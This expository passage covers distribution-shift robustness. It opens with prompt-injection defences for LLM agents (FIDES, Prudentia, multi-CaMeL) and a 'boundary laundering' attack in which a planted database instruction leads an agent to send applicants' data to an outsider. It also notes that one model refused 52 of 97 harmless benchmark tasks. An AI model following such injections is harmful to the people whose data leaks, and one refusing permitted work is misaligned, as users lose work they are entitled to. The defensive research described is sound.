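Such records are a form of *information-flow control*, an idea from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use it in a system called FIDES. Every piece of data has a label, and if $z$ derives from $x$ and $y$, its label is

$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y,$$

where $\sqcup$ gives the least restrictive label that respects both. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted letter is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one letter, and Ben, Carol and Dan the other, only Ben and Carol may read the summary. A policy might then say that the decision to send an e-mail must come from trusted data, and that every recipient must be among the permitted readers.

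This rule blocks too much when applied to an ordinary agent. Once the model has read an untrusted letter, all its later decisions are untrusted, so it can't send anything that requires a trusted decision. FIDES instead stores untrusted text in named variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

That isn't enough if the next step depends on what a letter contains, as when an agent should book an appointment only if the letter requests one. An isolated model can then read the letter and return only "yes" or "no". A designer may accept this one untrusted bit because it can't carry an instruction, though an opponent can still cause an unnecessary booking by getting the model to answer "yes".

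Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday computer tasks with injections planted in the data. The injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o. Against FIDES, they succeeded 21 times without its policy checks and never with them. Hiding text in variables was not enough by itself, because the planning model could still open them.

The zero is less impressive because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a hospital would have to label its data without first seeing the attacks.

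Costa and colleagues also found that adding the checks to the ordinary agent cut its completion rate on routine tasks from 93% to 20% in Slack, a messaging service, and from 99% to 38% in banking. FIDES recovers part of this loss by keeping the planning model's context trusted for longer.

Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES to make Prudentia, in which the planning model is given the policies and can take them into account when planning. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, and FIDES completed 50%. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24%.

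On WASP, a benchmark of attacks through web pages, injections diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read what other users had written. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent whose job is to act on letters.

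For tasks like that, Prudentia can ask the user to *endorse* a document, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If a letter lists ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But this also gives an opponent a single decision to target, because a hurried doctor who endorses a letter without noticing a hidden instruction removes the protection for everything in it.

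### Other people's text in a trusted channel

All these designs assume that the designer can tell which inputs an opponent controls. This is hard because people and programs pass on text that others wrote. A doctor may paste part of a referral letter into a request, and the system will treat the pasted words as the doctor's own.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found this problem between agents. They built a system of three agents, each protected with CaMeL. A coordinating agent got information about job applicants from a database agent and included a summary in its message to a third agent, which could send e-mail. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so an instruction planted in the database reached that agent's privileged model, which added a step that sent the applicants' data to an outsider. Each agent had followed its own rules. The researchers call this *boundary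 laundering*.

They also show that this can happen in other set-ups. Suppose a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, and some request leads one agent to include that data in a message to another. The receiving agent builds its plan from the message, so the plan depends on untrusted data no matter how well each agent protects itself.

Peters-Gill and colleagues label the text rather than the channel. In *multi-CaMeL*, a message between agents has two parts. One contains instructions for the receiving agent's privileged model, and the interpreter rejects that part if any of it derives from a tool's output. The other contains sealed values, which keep their labels and stay hidden from the privileged model. They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each model and set-up.

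| Model | Successful attacks: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed when not attacked: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
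| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. (Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test. On the other 45, its completion rate fell from 91% to 84% with either form of CaMeL.)

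*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on the original AgentDojo as comparable to that of unprotected agents. The multi-agent results are much worse, especially for older models. Most failures occur because a CaMeL agent writes its program before seeing any data. If a letter reveals that the agent should first check a second calendar, an ordinary agent can add that step, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program already provided for it. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, the two strongest models lost an average of 13.4 points with CaMeL in each agent and about one more point with multi-CaMeL.

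No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so on this test multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by 20.6 points without preventing any successful attacks. A designer who cared only about how often attacks succeed would leave it out. But the benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks, and an opponent can try others. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested. If such opponents are likely and a successful attack would be very harmful, multi-CaMeL's protection may justify the 20.6-point loss.

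Multi-CaMeL can still label untrusted data as trusted. The interpreter can miss some dependencies, for instance when an untrusted condition determines a value without appearing in it, and the value then keeps its trusted label. The letter the doctor pasted is also treated as trusted, because CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all trust the user's request. A hospital can reduce this problem by having staff attach letters as files, so that the text is labelled untrusted, as long as they remember to do it.

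### Harm without an opponent

Models also fail when nobody attacks them. The error rises from 16% to 58% at the routine-testing clinic, where every test order is genuine. A hospital that guarded only against forged orders would be unprepared for this increase.

The developers of these defences accept this limit. Costa and colleagues note that a language model can misread a request and do damage even when all its data is trusted. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can replace human approval only as a protection against attacks, because it doesn't stop a model from inventing facts or misunderstanding a task. It may even let some ordinary mistakes through. In several of Peters-Gill and colleagues' trials, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for different ones. The coordinating agent had already written its program, which continued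 with the wrong data.

Shlegeris's distinction provides the reply. Harm from ordinary shifts can be just as serious, but a designer can assess it by its frequency. Suppose one clinic in ten tests routinely and the rest resemble the original one. The rule that follows the test order then has an average error of

$$0.9\times16\%+0.1\times58\%=20.2\%,$$

about half that of "always healthy", the min-max choice. On average, "always healthy" becomes the better choice only if more than 57% of clinics test routinely.

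A designer who doesn't know whether there is an opponent can still assume one. Shlegeris compares this to cryptography, where researchers assume that someone reads every message, though usually nobody does, because a method that survives this also works in easier conditions. The argument is persuasive when the protection has little downside. In the clinic, ignoring the test order lowers accuracy by 24 points wherever doctors behave as they did before.

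An ordinary shift can also become an adversarial one. If an insurer starts paying clinics for each patient the model labels as sick, every clinic has a reason to order tests for everybody. If they all did, the model would label every patient as sick and be wrong about 60% of them. The share of clinics that tested routinely before the payments would be a poor guide to the share that do so afterwards.

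## Using past shifts to decide which part to guard

A hospital group that has already opened several clinics can check whether prevalence, testing habits or patients' ages changed from one clinic to the next, and guard whatever changed most. Namkoong argues for this approach in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, and considers the usual ambiguity sets arbitrary because researchers choose them mainly for mathematical convenience.

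### Dividing a loss in performance

To learn from a past shift, the group has to find out which part of it increased the model's error. Suppose the model that follows the test order moves from the original clinic to the routine-testing one, and its error rises from 16% to 58%. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* divides this rise between a change in the inputs X and a change in the relation between X and the label Y.

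The difficulty is that losses for the same input can be compared only if both clinics have such patients. The method therefore introduces a *shared distribution* $S$ over inputs, with density proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities at the old and new clinics. It is high only for inputs that are common at both. Let $\ell_P(X)$ be the expected loss for input $X$ at the old clinic and $\ell_Q(X)$ the expected loss at the new one. The rise in risk is then the sum of three differences:

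$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]\big).$$

The middle difference keeps the mix of inputs fixed and changes only the relation between inputs and labels, so it measures the Y|X shift. The outer two differences measure the X shift. In the clinic example, 79% of patients in the shared distribution are tested, compared with 48% at the original clinic and 90% at the new one.

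| Mix of tested and untested patients | Error for each kind of patient | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | Original clinic | 16.0% |
| Shared | Original clinic | 21.3% |
| Shared | Routine-testing clinic | 55.8% |
| Routine-testing clinic | Routine-testing clinic | 58.0% |

The step from the second row to the third accounts for 82% of the rise.

If the first difference is large, the new clinic has more of the patients on whom the model always did poorly, and reweighting the old data may help. A large second difference suggests that the records lack an important variable or that the group needs fresh labels from the new clinic. If the third is large, the group should collect and label examples of the new kinds of patient. To estimate these differences, the group trains a second model to tell the two clinics' inputs apart and uses its uncertainty to set the weights for the shared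 distribution.

The method has given sensible answers where the cause was known. *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes its use on a model that predicts employment. When the training data included only people aged 25 or under, the method attributed the loss on the general population to new kinds of input. When a model trained on West Virginia data without information about education was used in Maryland, the method attributed the loss to a Y|X shift.

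The method doesn't identify causes by itself. Only the doctors' habits differed between the two clinics, yet the method reports some X shift and a lot of Y|X shift, because those are its only two categories. It also needs labelled cases from the new clinic, so it can explain a shift only after it has happened.

### Which shifts did the damage in real tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, mostly comparing one place with another. They looked at 169 pairs of distributions between which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Y|X shift was the main cause of the fall in 80% of the pairs, according to their summary, and caused more than half of it in 87.2%, according to their results section. They then studied seven shifts more closely, testing 22 methods with 200 settings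 each.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost, in points | Share due to a changed relation | $R^2$ between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
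| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift by resampling because they found few natural shifts in which the inputs were the main problem. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy on the old distribution predicts its accuracy on the new one. The prediction is good in the two rows where the X shift dominates and poor in the others, so choosing the model that does best on the old distribution is much less reliable when the relation between X and Y changes.

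Liu and Wang's group suspect that missing variables cause most Y|X shifts in tabular data. A one-bedroom flat rents for $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh, so if a table omits the city, the relation between a flat's listed features and its rent will differ between the two places. Missing variables are less likely to cause such shifts in photographs, because people label photographs by looking at them.

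Their income example shows how a missing variable can reduce accuracy in a new place. A model made of many decision trees, trained on 20,000 Californians, predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was right 81.7% of the time in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. To find where the relation between the inputs and income had changed, the researchers fitted one model per place over the shared distribution, then used a small decision tree to describe the people about whom the two models disagreed. These were mostly college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education, where language matters. Adding a variable for English ability gave 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, which cut the accuracy gap by about four-fifths. The researchers call this an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis, and it required several thousand records from Puerto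 Rico.

The problem can go unnoticed on common benchmarks. The researchers measured *relative regret*, the percentage by which a transferred model's error exceeds the lowest achievable error on the new distribution. At the routine-testing clinic it would be $58/40-1=45\%$. It was small for demographic splits of several popular datasets, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women. A robust method that does well on those splits has therefore faced little change in the relation between inputs and labels.

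The 80% figure covers shifts that seriously damaged a model's performance, which are the right ones to study for a designer who wants to prevent such damage. It is weaker evidence of how often relations change in general. The 169 pairs also come from a handful of datasets and share many of their starting points, so they amount to far fewer independent observations.

### How robust methods did on the same data

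Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed from one shift to another. DRO's results varied widely with its settings, and methods designed for fairness or unbalanced data performed about as well as the ordinary tree models they were built on. An August 2025 version of the study, by Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong, covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Y|X shifts were again the most common, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Model type and tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

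Namkoong presents an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that supports the same conclusion. Switching from a linear model or neural network to trees had a large effect, while changing the ambiguity set helped for one outcome and not for another. DRO was unreliable even when the researchers scored each model by its worst state. For one DRO model trained on California, they extracted the worst-case distribution it had guarded against, but it didn't resemble any of the real target states. Training tree models on that distribution improved the worst result among 50 states but lowered overall accuracy.

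*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission or loan repayment, with 100 rounds of tuning for each method. No method consistently beat ordinary tree models. The robust methods that narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new data did so by lowering accuracy on the old data. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, who also built the TableShift benchmark, had earlier compared more than 340,000 configurations and found that tree models performed well on subgroups. Kolesnikov (2023) tested ten methods on three industrial regression datasets, and ordinary training also performed well.

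The two benchmarks give different results on what causes the loss of accuracy. In TableShift, the loss grew with the change in how common each label was, with a correlation of about 0.7, and had no clear relation to measured changes in X or in Y|X. An exploratory analysis suggested that changes in X explained more of the remaining loss than changes in Y|X did.

Part of this disagreement may come from the categories. Suppose prevalence at the clinic falls from 40% to 10% while doctors keep their habits. TableShift would record a change in the labels. But the share of tested patients also falls, from 48% to 27%, and the rule's error on tested patients rises from 25% to 67% because far fewer of them are now sick. The same event is a label shift in one study's terms and a mixture of X and Y|X shift in the other's. (The overall error rises only from 16% to 19%, since the rule does better on untested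 patients.)

The correlation also depends heavily on four of the 15 tasks. These four had the largest changes in labels and lost between 11 and 34 points of accuracy, while no other task lost more than 6.3 points.

A similar difference explains why TableShift shows a strong correlation (0.81) between accuracy on the old and new distributions, while the table above mostly doesn't. TableShift pools all its tasks, and an easy task tends to be easy on both distributions. Liu and Wang's group compared models within one task, as a designer would when choosing between them.

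The performance loss also depends on which places are compared. Both benchmarks include predicting income from US census data across regions. Performance drops by 1.25 points in TableShift's version, compared with 10.3 points for the move from California to Puerto Rico in the other. A hospital group that wants to know what usually shifts therefore needs records from clinics like the ones it plans to open, rather than a general benchmark.

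### Learning what to guard from several environments

If the group has data from several clinics, an algorithm can use the differences between them to shape the ambiguity set. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, start from a Wasserstein ball and give each input variable $i$ a weight $w_i\ge 1$. Moving a record from $x$ to $x'$ then costs

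$$c_w(x,x')=\sum_i w_i^2\,(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

and the labels stay fixed. With a weight of 10, changing a variable by one unit costs 100 times as much as with a weight of 1, so the same budget moves it only a tenth as far. The aim is to put high weights on variables whose relation to the label is stable and low weights on the others. In a photograph of a bird, for example, the adversary should be free to change the background but not the bird.

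The algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains the model against the worst distribution in the current ball, then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\text{average loss across environments}\;+\;\alpha\times\text{largest gap in loss between two environments},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much stability counts. Since no weight is below 1, the resulting set is smaller than the unweighted ball of the same radius, which is meant to avoid its excessive pessimism. The method assumes that some group of variables predicts the label equally well everywhere, and that the remaining variables add nothing once those are known. The researchers report more even performance across simulated and real shifts than with ordinary training or an unweighted ball.

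A perturbation set can also be learned from data. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a generator on pairs of an input and an altered version of it, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting. The perturbation set of a new image is everything the generator can produce from it within a limited range of its internal settings. This covers changes that no simple per-pixel limit can describe, but only changes similar to those in the training pairs.

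A third approach keeps the set but changes the objective. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) treats past and future environments as draws from one distribution and minimises a chosen quantile of the model's risk across them. Suppose nine of ten past clinics resembled the original and one tested routinely. Following the test order has an error of at most 16% at the nine similar clinics, so a designer who wants good results at 90% of clinics would choose it. A designer who wants good results at all ten would choose "always healthy", which has an error of 40%. Past clinics therefore supply the probabilities that the quantile standard discussed earlier lacked, assuming future clinics come from the same source.

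This approach depends on the number of environments, however many patients each one has. If a finished model has run at $n$ clinics and the next is drawn from the same source, the chance that the next has a higher error than all the others is at most $1/(n+1)$. For 95% confidence that the highest error so far is at least as high as the error at 95% of all clinics, the model must have run at 59 clinics, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%.

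Few developers have that many. *Language for Distribution Shifts* describes a sepsis warning system that Epic, a medical software company, developed from the records of 400,000 patients in three health systems. An outside evaluation later found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and burdened staff with alerts. The evaluation doesn't establish that a shift caused these problems. If each health system counts as one environment, the bound on the chance that the next is the worst yet is 25%.

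### Directions that never varied

All these methods assume that we can identify the future shift from past data. Suppose the hospital group has opened 100 clinics. Prevalence ranged from 20% to 60%, but at every clinic doctors ordered the test for 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Predicting that patients are sick exactly when a doctor ordered the test gave an error between 14% and 18% at every clinic, while the error of "always healthy" ranged from 20% to 60%. These results suggest guarding against changes in prevalence and relying on the test order.

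Doctors at the next clinic test routinely, and the error there is 58%. Data from a thousand earlier clinics would have led to the same choice, because none of it would have shown what happens when doctors change their habits. The quantile method would have chosen the same rule at every level. A method that compares losses between environments would have found a gap of only 4 points.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024) analyse this problem in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. A linear version shows how it works. In environment $e$, let

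$$X=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y=b^{*\top}X+\xi .$$

Here $A_e$ is the environment's shift, $\eta$ is the natural variation between patients, and $\xi$ is noise. Hidden causes may link $\eta$ and $\xi$, so an ordinary regression of $Y$ on $X$ doesn't recover $b^*$. A model with coefficients $b$ makes the error

$$Y-b^\top X=(b^*-b)^\top A_e+(b^*-b)^\top\eta+\xi .$$

If a new environment shifts the inputs in some direction $u$, a vector of length 1, with a mean square of up to $\gamma$, the worst expected squared error is

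$$\mathbb{E}\big[((b^*-b)^\top\eta+\xi)^2\big]+\gamma\,\big(u^\top(b^*-b)\big)^2 .$$

Only the second term grows with the shift. If past environments also varied in direction $u$, the designer can work out $u^\top b^*$ from how average outcomes moved with the inputs. Setting $u^\top b$ to that value removes the second term, however large $\gamma$ becomes. This is how *invariance methods*, which look for a relation between inputs and labels that holds in every training environment, get their advantage over ordinary regression.

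If no past environment varied in direction $u$, the training data contain only a correlation that mixes the true effect with the effect of hidden causes. Many values of $u^\top b^*$ fit the data equally well but give different robust risks, so the robust risk is not identifiable. Kostin and colleagues therefore take a second worst case, over all the values of $u^\top b^*$ that fit the data.

Suppose we know only that $u^\top b^*$ lies between −1 and 1, and ordinary regression estimates it at 0.8. With $\gamma=25$, the second term can reach $25\times1.8^2=81$ for the regression. The invariance method cannot correct that estimate, so it may do no better. Setting $u^\top b$ to zero, which means ignoring the input in that direction, limits the term to 25. No other choice has a lower limit, because the possible values are symmetric around zero. A larger shift increases these limits in proportion,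 so the worst-case error now grows without bound for every method, and the methods differ only in how fast it grows.

Kostin and colleagues prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal in this situation. In their experiments, those methods fell further behind the best achievable robustness as more of the test shift lay in directions absent from training. The linear model assumes that $b^*$ never changes, which makes past data more useful than it would otherwise be. A designer whose environments have varied in only a few ways should therefore expect little from invariance methods when something else changes.

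Partial knowledge of what can change still helps if the learner can get the right feedback. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) assume the true perturbation set is unknown but belongs to a known collection. In the earlier example of records whose "ordered" and "billed" entries always agree, suppose a forger can edit one entry but the hospital doesn't know which. A model that uses only the "ordered" entry is safe if the forger can edit only the "billed" entry, and vice versa. The hospital can learn which model to use from a single successful forgery, but not from genuine records, because their two entries always agree.

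Lechner and colleagues study a learner with access to a *perfect attack oracle*, which takes a model and an input and returns an alteration that fools the model whenever one exists. Given a collection of candidate perturbation sets, this learner can succeed in some cases where success had not been proven for a completely unknown set. These include some sets of rules on which a learner that sees examples one at a time could make mistakes indefinitely. Real attack tests are weaker because they can miss an alteration that works. For ordinary shifts, the nearest equivalent would be to run the model at a clinic chosen because it differs from the others.

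### Whether past shifts predict later ones

To test the premise directly, researchers would need a long series of shifts with labelled data from each. Before each deployment, they would use only earlier records to write down a prediction of which component would cause the most loss. Afterwards, they would divide the actual loss among the components and check the prediction. With three equally likely components, a random guess would be right a third of the time. Twelve correct predictions out of 20 would be good evidence, because guessing would get 12 or more right only about 1.3% of the time.

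A correct forecast helps only if guarding against the predicted shift improves the model. The researchers would therefore also compare three models at each deployment: an ordinary one, one guarded according to the forecast, and one guarded against the component that actually shifted. If the third did no better than the ordinary model, better forecasting wouldn't help.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* includes ten tasks with training data from several groups, such as different schools or regions, and a test set from a group not seen in training. Six of the methods it tests use the differences between training groups to try to learn what will carry over to a new one. None consistently beat ordinary tree models on the new group. This counts against the premise that methods can learn from past shifts how to handle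 new ones, although the fault could lie with the algorithms, most of which came from work on images.

The table of seven shifts also shows that one past shift can be a poor guide to the next. In the public health insurance task, the loss between 2010 and 2017 came mostly from changes in the inputs, and only 13% came from a changed relation between inputs and outcome. In the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, the changed relation accounted for 62% of the loss. A designer who relied on the 2010–2017 shift would have guarded the inputs and been poorly prepared for the move to Louisiana.

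Namkoong also describes an attempt to build the ambiguity set from observed shifts. For the move to Louisiana, the relation between income and insurance coverage had changed the most, so the researchers built DRO models that guarded selected variables together with the label. Performance varied a lot depending on which variables they selected. This suggests that the choice of what to guard can matter, but the researchers drew on the shift between the two states to make that choice, and a designer wouldn't have seen that shift before the move.

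The premise looks better when new conditions lie within the range of old ones. The radius that Guo learned from earlier problems worked much better inside that range than outside it. Shifts over time can also follow a regular pattern, such as a winter rise in respiratory infections. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that neural networks for tabular data often deteriorate on data with trends and periodic patterns. They trace part of the failure to how researchers split the data into training and validation sets. Trends and cycles should be predictable from past data, so this failure is stronger evidence against the methods than against the premise.

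None of these studies compares forecasts of the damaging component with the shifts that followed over a long series. Past shifts may also be a better guide to the size of the next shift than to its direction. If clinics have typically differed by about the same distance, but in a different direction each time, the group could use that distance as the radius of a ball. Li and colleagues' bounds favour DRO in that case.

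## What guarding one part does to accuracy and to the other parts

In the clinic, guarding one part of the distribution lowers accuracy and leaves another part more exposed, which is a problem for a designer who can't forecast the next shift. Always predicting "healthy" guards against any change in doctors' testing habits, but it lowers accuracy at the original clinic by 24 points and makes errors more sensitive to a change in prevalence. In an epidemic with 70% of patients sick and testing habits unchanged, following the test order gives an error of $0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.2=13\%$, while always predicting "healthy" gives 70%.

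The clinic's model has only one input, so it can't do much better. Most research on this question studies adversarial training of image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs.

### Why a robust model can have to give up accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed the problem with one strong feature and many weak ones that Dohmatob later restated. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

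$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

In this example, $p=0.95$. The average of the $d$ weak features has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. If $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time, but less than 1% of the time after an adversary shifts each feature by $2\eta$ against the label.

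No other way of combining the features avoids the problem. Take 1,000 cases and a model that gets 10 of them wrong. The strong feature is wrong in 50 cases. Even if all 10 errors are among those 50, the model gets the other 40 right, so it follows the weak features in at least 80% of the cases where they conflict with the strong one. Now let the adversary reverse the weak features everywhere. In the 950 cases where the strong feature is correct, the altered input looks exactly like an ordinary conflict, and the model again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time. This time they are wrong, so it gets at most 190 right. (In the remaining 50 cases every feature is now wrong, and this model fails on all of them.) In general, a model with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

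$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is 19% for a model with 99% ordinary accuracy and 76% for one with 96%. Using only the strong feature gives 95% either way. More data wouldn't help, because even the most accurate classifier possible for this distribution fails under attack.

One objection is that people recognise photographs accurately and aren't fooled by tiny changes, so accuracy and robustness don't seem to conflict there. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, perhaps because they use brittle features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, a model that depends on such features will lose accuracy when it can no longer use them. This is plausible, but it leaves open how closely real images resemble the constructed problem. Experiments on handwritten digits offer some support. An ordinary linear model put weight on pixels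 weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one put none on pixels below a certain correlation. An ordinary model trained only on the well-correlated pixels was also fairly robust, and adding more pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness.

Adversarial training can also raise ordinary accuracy when training data are scarce. The gain was clearest on the digits. As the training sets grew, the gain shrank and then became a loss.

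### How large the loss is now

The measured loss of ordinary accuracy depends on which models are compared. *VanillaBench* (2026) collected results for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 4/255 of its range. Robust models had ordinary accuracies of 50% to 84%, compared with 93.58% for the reference model. On the benchmark's worst track, the mean gap to the best ordinary model was 29.47 points, but the best ordinary models also have better architectures. Against ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, the gap on ImageNet was 8.52 points, which is the better estimate of how much the training itself reduces accuracy.

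A designer who accepts this loss still does not get full protection. The ImageNet models classified only 26% to 64% of attacked photographs correctly. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained networks on attacks of several strengths at once and tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Largest change per pixel value | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 (larger) |
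|---|---|---|
| None | 92.08% | 94.19% |
| 1/255 | 86.44% | 88.98% |
| 2/255 | 80.44% | 82.62% |
| 4/255 | 66.69% | 69.40% |
| 8/255 | 43.45% | 48.27% |

Researchers have tried many ways to ease the conflict. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists objectives that balance the two kinds of accuracy, extra weight on misclassified examples, and additional unlabelled data. (Defences for language-model agents have a similar cost in completed tasks.)

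### Relying more on the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that training against adversarial attacks can make a model rely more on *spurious features*, which correlate with the label in training but don't determine it, such as the background of a photograph. Many researchers had assumed that attacks work because models use these features. If so, training against attacks should make a model rely on them less and do better under ordinary shifts.

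Their theory uses linear regression with weights $\theta$. The outcome depends only on *core* features, and the spurious ones are correlated with those. If the adversary may move the input by a distance of up to $\epsilon$, the worst squared error on a record is

$$\big(\,|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\big)^2 .$$

The attack therefore adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to every error, where the norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ depends on how we measure the adversary's budget. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the total size of the changes to all features, an $\ell_2$ budget limits the straight-line distance the input moves, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the largest change to any one feature.

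Suppose a hospital's records contain two measurements that were almost always equal in training, one reflecting the disease and the other the hospital's routine. A model that puts all its weight on the first and a model that splits its weight evenly will make nearly the same predictions on the training data but different predictions under attack.

| Budget | Added error, all weight on the core feature | Added error, weight split evenly |
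|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\epsilon$ | $0.5\,\epsilon$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\epsilon$ | $0.71\,\epsilon$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

With an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ budget, splitting the weight between the core and spurious features forces the adversary to spread its changes, so adversarial training favours the split. At a hospital with a different routine, the split model then makes errors that a model using only the core feature would have avoided. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary can change both features by the full budget, so splitting the weight doesn't help unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, it needs only a third of the weight for the same effect, and the added error falls to $0.67\,\epsilon$. The same pattern appeared in simulations, where models that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable to broken correlations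 than models restricted to the core ones.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 image classifiers that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with $\ell_2$ attacks and ten with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. One test pastes objects onto backgrounds taken either from the same class or at random, and measures how much accuracy falls with the random ones. Accuracy fell more than it did for an ordinary model in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models. In the worst reported case, an $\ell_2$ model lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary model. On Waterbirds, where 95% of training photographs show land birds on land or water birds on water, all ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models lost more accuracy than an ordinary model when the background didn't match the bird.

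The $\ell_2$ results are hard to attribute to chance, but the $\ell_\infty$ results, five and six out of ten, are about what one would see if $\ell_\infty$ training made no difference.

A further test compared two kinds of shift. Under noise and blur, which degrade the object and the background alike, the robust models' accuracy fell in proportion to their lower ordinary accuracy. It fell by more than that on photographs of household objects taken in people's homes. The researchers attribute the extra drop to the unfamiliar backgrounds, but these photographs also show objects from unusual angles, which may explain part of it.

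A spurious feature can improve accuracy under attack as long as its correlation with the class holds. When the researchers tinted CIFAR-10 photographs so that colour correlated with class, models trained on the tinted images were more accurate under attack on a test set tinted the same way. Relying on such correlations would therefore raise a model's score on any benchmark whose test images share them with the training set.

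### When small attacks help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which adversarial perturbations make a model more robust to such shifts. In their setup, the data has two features, and each forms two clusters, one per label. The core feature always matches the label, and the spurious one matches it with probability $\zeta$. A feature is more *separable* if its clusters are further apart relative to their spread. They train a classifier, perturb the training data against it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compare the two classifiers on balanced data, where the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

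The second classifier showed no reliable gain with $\ell_2$ perturbations. With small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and a moderate spurious correlation, it did better across a broad range of separabilities. With a severe correlation, it did better only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one.

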